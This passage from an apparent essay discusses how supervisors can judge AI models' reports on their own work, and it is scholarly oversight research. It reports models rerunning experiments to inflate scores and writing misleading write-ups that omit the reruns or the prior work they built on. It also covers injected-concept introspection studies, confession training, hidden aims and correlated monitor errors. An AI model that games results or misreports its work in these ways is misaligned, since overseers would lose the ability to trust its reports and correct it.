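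A student who asks a well-tested model when Hume died can easily meet all four conditions without opening a link. If she asks when one of his minor correspondents died, she probably fails the first, but she can still open the cited page and learn the date from its author. If a model has persuaded her to support a policy, she may know some of the facts it mentioned, but feeling convinced gives her little extra reason to think the policy is right. She can reasonably check more when a mistake would do more harm. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers whatever label came with them, which is sensible if it leads them to ask a doctor.

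## Relying on model claims in oversight

A student who asks a well-tested model for the date of Hume's death can rely on testers who compared the model's dates with letters and biographies. Supervisors of AI systems often have no comparable sources to check a claim against. Suppose a coding model repairs a program that handles customer records overnight, then reports in the morning that it found the fault, that all the tests passed and that it left the records alone. The supervisor has four hours to review forty such reports.

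An overseer could rerun the tests for a few of a model's outputs, and she may ask a second model to grade the rest. If something looks odd, she may ask the first model why it did what it did. The models' answers differ from a claim about a date in who else could confirm them and in how training might have distorted them.

| Claim | Other evidence | How training could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hume died on 25 August 1776" | Letters and biographies | It may reward confident guesses |
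| "All the tests passed" | Logs, or another run of the tests | A false report of success may earn the reward for success |
| "The other model's report is accurate" | A person with time to reread the work | Raters may have preferred verdicts that sounded right |
| "I chose this repair because it was the safest" | The model's activations, and what it does in other situations | Developers teach models what to say about themselves |

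A training question about a date can be graded against a fixed answer key, but the grade for a piece of work may depend partly on the model's own account of it. Suppose a model that has failed at a task gets zero points for admitting it and one point if the grader believes a false claim of success. If graders catch 70% of false claims and there is no penalty for being caught, lying scores 0.3 points on average, so training makes lying more likely. With a penalty of *c* points, lying scores 0.3 − 0.7*c* on average, and honesty scores higher only if *c* is above about 0.43. If graders catch only 20% of false claims, *c* has to be above 4.

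### Reports on finished work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way to improve a language model after its first stage of training. The models had to carry out the whole research project and write it up. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

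Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only what the task allowed, Sol's method achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups nevertheless implied success. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for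 some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also described in detail new methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on. Epoch later tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training text probably included the SDPO paper. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO but never named it, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO" while working. Owen and Bye are unsure how far the misleading claims reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. The test covered a few models and one task, so it doesn't show how common such reports are.

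Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, which is a problem for the theories of testimony. Fricker defines trustworthiness for one utterance at a time. A supervisor could know that every sentence in a report is true and still falsely conclude that the method works, because the report leaves out the nine runs that scored worse and so implies that she has seen everything that matters.

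She can partly address this by asking how many runs the model made and what each one scored. The model's answer then has to either include the reruns or be false, and she can check it against the logs. Epoch's staff could expose the reruns because they had the transcripts and didn't have to rely on the model's account. A supervisor who keeps only the final reports would not have that evidence.

### What a model could know about itself

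Logs may show that a model deleted a file, but they don't always show why. People are usually the best source on such questions about themselves, because they have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without watching your own behaviour. A doctor relies on this access when asking a patient where it hurts. If a model had it too, the model would be the best-placed witness to testify about itself. If not, a supervisor might learn just as much by asking somebody else to read the logs.

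In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. To show what weaker definitions miss, they describe a man whose temperature someone takes while he sleeps. When he wakes, he reads the thermometer and correctly says he has a fever. His report depends on the state of his body, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

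Their own test also concerned temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks a model's next token. They asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or creatures from a video game, then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same kind of sentence, and neither judgement beat chance.

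The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted itself better, so it seems to have used information that the examples did not contain. But in a study of grammar, models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey also describes experiments in which something in the prompt biased a model's answer, and the model then justified the answer without mentioning the bias. It calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

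### Experiments with injected concepts

A model's self-reports are hard to test because researchers seldom know what state the model is in. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by inducing a known state in the model.

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that roughly represents bread.
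3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it notices one.
4. Add the pattern to its activations on some trials but not others, and compare the answers.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own writing. Injection did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

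In another of these experiments, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's earlier answer, where it made no sense, and the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before that answer, the model said it had intended the word. A model's report of its intentions can therefore depend on its earlier internal states, as a good self-report should, but someone who can alter those states can make the report false.

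In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. Across the places where they injected the pattern, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of intelligible answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, so injection evidently makes it accept some false suggestions too.

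Even when a model correctly reports an injected thought, it may not be detecting an internal state as such. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. The models still could not tell the two cases apart when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to oddity would explain these results, but they do not conclude that models cannot introspect.

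A supervisor could still use the model as an alarm that signals a problem without identifying it, much as people use smoke alarms. But she could not rely on the model's explanation of the problem.

Training can greatly improve the reports. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models that, when tested on concepts absent from the training, detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. However, a model may learn to give correct reports without using the state it reports on. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training produced this shortcut and that altering the internal signal during training prevented it. All of this work tests simple, artificial states, such as an injected concept of "bread", so it does not show that a model can correctly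 report why it took an action such as deleting a file.

### Training models to confess

Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to admit when it had broken its instructions or OpenAI's policies. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of the training the model did a task and then wrote a separate report on whether it had followed the rules. Another model graded this report for accuracy. An accurate report of cheating received the same reward as an accurate report of following the rules, so the model no longer had anything to gain from falsely reporting success.

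*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes 12 evaluations meant to provoke misbehaviour, including one that asked for a program that would run in almost no time, which was impossible. Five of the 12 concerned hallucination. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

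The breakdown omits the remaining 4.7% of responses. Among the rest, 44% contained a hallucination, compared with 78% of answers with a confession and about 6% of those without one. These reports are therefore far more informative than the style of an answer, which barely helped the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. However, those readers were judging different models and questions, and these percentages would be different for ordinary work in which mistakes are rarer.

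Models confess only to what they recognise as wrong. ML Safety Newsletter attributes every failure to confess in these tests to confusion rather than an attempt to hide something. The models in Epoch's test did recognise that their reruns would inflate the scores, so this kind of training might have made them say so.

Confessions could also stop working if developers punished the behaviour that models confessed to. Such training would favour models that misbehave and keep quiet as much as models that behave well and report honestly. The OpenAI researchers therefore rewarded confessions and task performance on separate examples. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two further by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the main model works. Training the reporter then cannot change what the main model does. The same paper describes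 an experiment in which models that had learned to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted to hidden aims acquired in other training.

### Trusting some statements and dismissing others

Petruzella complains that people trust models on most subjects but dismiss what models say about themselves, and the complaint also applies to supervisors. On this argument, anyone who treats a model's other outputs as testimony is committed to judging all its statements as they would judge a speaker's. Rejecting a statement because of its subject, without considering whether it is likely to be true, seems more convenient than cautious.

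Petruzella distinguishes between a model's statements about its limits ("I can't see today's news"), its preferences, its feelings and its conscious experience. People tend to accept statements about limits, which help them use the system, and dismiss statements about conscious experience, which might create moral obligations.

The difference is due partly to convenience and partly to whether the claims can be checked. The OpenAI researchers could score confessions because they knew what the model had done, but nobody has a comparable way to score a claim about conscious experience. Even so, a supervisor who dismissed everything a model says about itself would lose the information in its confessions.

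Petruzella also describes a "credibility trap". When developers train a model to say something about itself, the model may say it only because of the training. This applies as much to reassuring statements as to disturbing ones. Suppose that after developers train models to deny having hidden aims, 99% of the models without such aims deny having them, and so do 97% of the models with them. A supervisor then learns almost nothing from a denial. But a model with hidden aims is three times as likely to admit to them as a model without them is, so an admission should make her more suspicious. Hume advised people to trust witnesses less when they have an interest in what they affirm, and a supervisor can similarly give more weight to statements that go against a model's training.

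### When two checkers miss the same mistake

To get through forty reports, the supervisor might have two AI checkers read each one and look only at those that either of them flags. If each checker misses 10% of bad reports, she might expect both to miss only 1%. That is right only if their mistakes are independent. In general, the probability that both miss a bad report is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

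where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064. Out of 1,000 bad reports, 64 would get past both checkers instead of 10. When the first checker misses a bad report, the second misses it too 64% of the time.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four or more options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree at most a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and answering test questions differs from spotting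 a misleading report, so it is not a value of *ρ*.

A supervisor can measure *ρ* for her own checkers by giving them reports she knows are bad. If two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 bad reports, and 64 of those are missed by both, then *ρ* = (0.064 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.6. Her planted reports need to resemble the real ones, since checkers may agree on crude errors and differ on subtle ones, or the reverse.

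If the correlation is high, she may do better with a less accurate checker of a different kind. Suppose rerunning the tests misses 25% of bad reports, independently of which ones the first AI checker misses. Then 2.5% of bad reports get past both the first AI checker and the tests, compared with 6.4% for the two AI checkers.

Checkers also share mistakes when they read the same incomplete report. If both had seen only Sol's write-up, neither could have found the reruns, however different their training, but a checker with access to the logs could have. Novelty is harder to check because it depends on what other people have already done. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, small changes to the task setup can produce very different verdicts from AI judges.

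### Knowledge or reliability as a standard for action

After all these checks, the supervisor still has to decide whether to release the repaired program. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued in "Knowledge and Action" (2008) that a person should treat a statement as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Their best-known example is someone who sells a lottery ticket for a penny before the draw because she reasons that it will lose. The ticket will very probably lose, but she doesn't know this, and her reasoning seems bad. Under an alternative standard, she may act on a claim if the process that produced it is reliable enough for the stakes. This standard also explains what is wrong with selling the ticket, provided its expected winnings exceed a penny.

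The strongest argument for the knowledge standard in oversight is that average accuracy can hide errors in the reports that matter, just as it can hide a model's guesses about obscure people. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, succeeding at 980 and failing at 20. It reports success on all 980 successes and on 12 of the failures.

| Tasks | True reports of success | False reports of success | Share true |
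|---|---|---|---|
| 950 easier tasks | 950 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 hardest tasks | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| All | 980 | 12 | 98.8% |

If the supervisor relies on the overall figure, she will trust a report about a hard task far too much. Even if the report is true, she does not know that it is, because a similar report could easily have been false. Under the knowledge standard, she should look further. Supporters of the reliability standard can answer that she should have used the 71%. But she may not know which tasks count as hard, and a model capable of deceiving her might report falsely only where she is unlikely to check.

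The best case for the reliability standard is that it tells her how much checking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *c* the cost of a check that would settle the matter. She should check if

*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose *p* is 0.98 and a check costs $50. If a false report would cost $1,000, the expected loss from accepting it is $20, so she should accept it. If a false report could expose the customer records at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000, so she should check. She cannot decide whether to check based only on whether she knows the report is true. The philosopher Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased but still looks at the patient's notes before operating, because a mistake would be serious.

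Some actions also do not seem to require knowing that a claim is true. If a monitoring program estimates a 30% chance that a model is copying customer data, the supervisor should stop the model, even though she does not know that it is copying anything. Defenders of the knowledge standard can reply that she knows there is a substantial chance of copying, and that this is her reason for acting.

That reply makes the two standards nearly the same. The supervisor may act on a report she does not know to be true, as long as she knows how reliable such reports are and how much harm a mistake would do. This seems the right rule for most oversight. Under it, her evidence of reliability matters more than the report itself, and a single good average from easy tasks is not enough evidence.

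### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a proposal from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describe what that evidence might include. They leave open whether AI systems have justified beliefs and focus on how the systems affect people. In their view, an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. They ask for three properties.

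- *Competence.* Before wide deployment, a system should meet agreed standards for its subject, with experts supervising the tests. It should distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, keep its information up to date, and assess the trustworthiness of other AI systems it relies on.
- *Falsifiability.* On request, the system should explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.
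- *Epistemic virtue.* The system should be truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge and willing to revise its views. What counts is whether it reliably behaves this way, whatever its internal states.

Falsifiability would have helped most with the write-ups in Epoch's test. A model required to list every run and the result that would count against its method could not have left out the reruns without stating something false. But Marchal and colleagues accept that the reasoning models write out may only justify an answer they had already reached. They hope that research on models' internal computations will eventually let auditors check this. They also cite evidence that people sometimes ignore complex explanations, or trust a system more just because it offers an explanation.

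Competence and virtue are easier to test, but a model that can deceive may pass the tests and still give a false report when it has failed at a task and nothing else would reveal the failure.

Marchal and colleagues want trust in AI systems to rest partly on institutions. AI systems would carry secure credentials identifying their developer and model version. Signed records would show who created a piece of content, why, and on whose authority. When two systems disagreed, a third could examine their logs and decide between them, although it might share their mistakes. The public and experts would help set acceptable error rates in fields such as medicine and law, and there would be procedures for retracting false outputs.

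Some would go further and require a named person to answer for every claim. If machines can't take responsibility for what they say, as Sparrow and Flenady argue, somebody else has to. A person who must answer for a claim has a reason to check it, and people who relied on it can ask her what the report left out. But if each of the supervisor's 40 reports contains 30 claims, she has four hours to check 1,200 claims, or 12 seconds for each. Her signature then wouldn't show that she had checked them, and if one proved false, the company would be blaming her for a claim she didn't have time to check.

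She could reasonably answer personally for the few claims where a mistake would be serious, such as the claim that the model left the customer records alone. For the others, a named person could answer for the decision to accept them without checking each one, and for the tests behind that decision. That person would need the authority to order more checks or reduce the number of reports if the tests showed that the model's claims were too unreliable.
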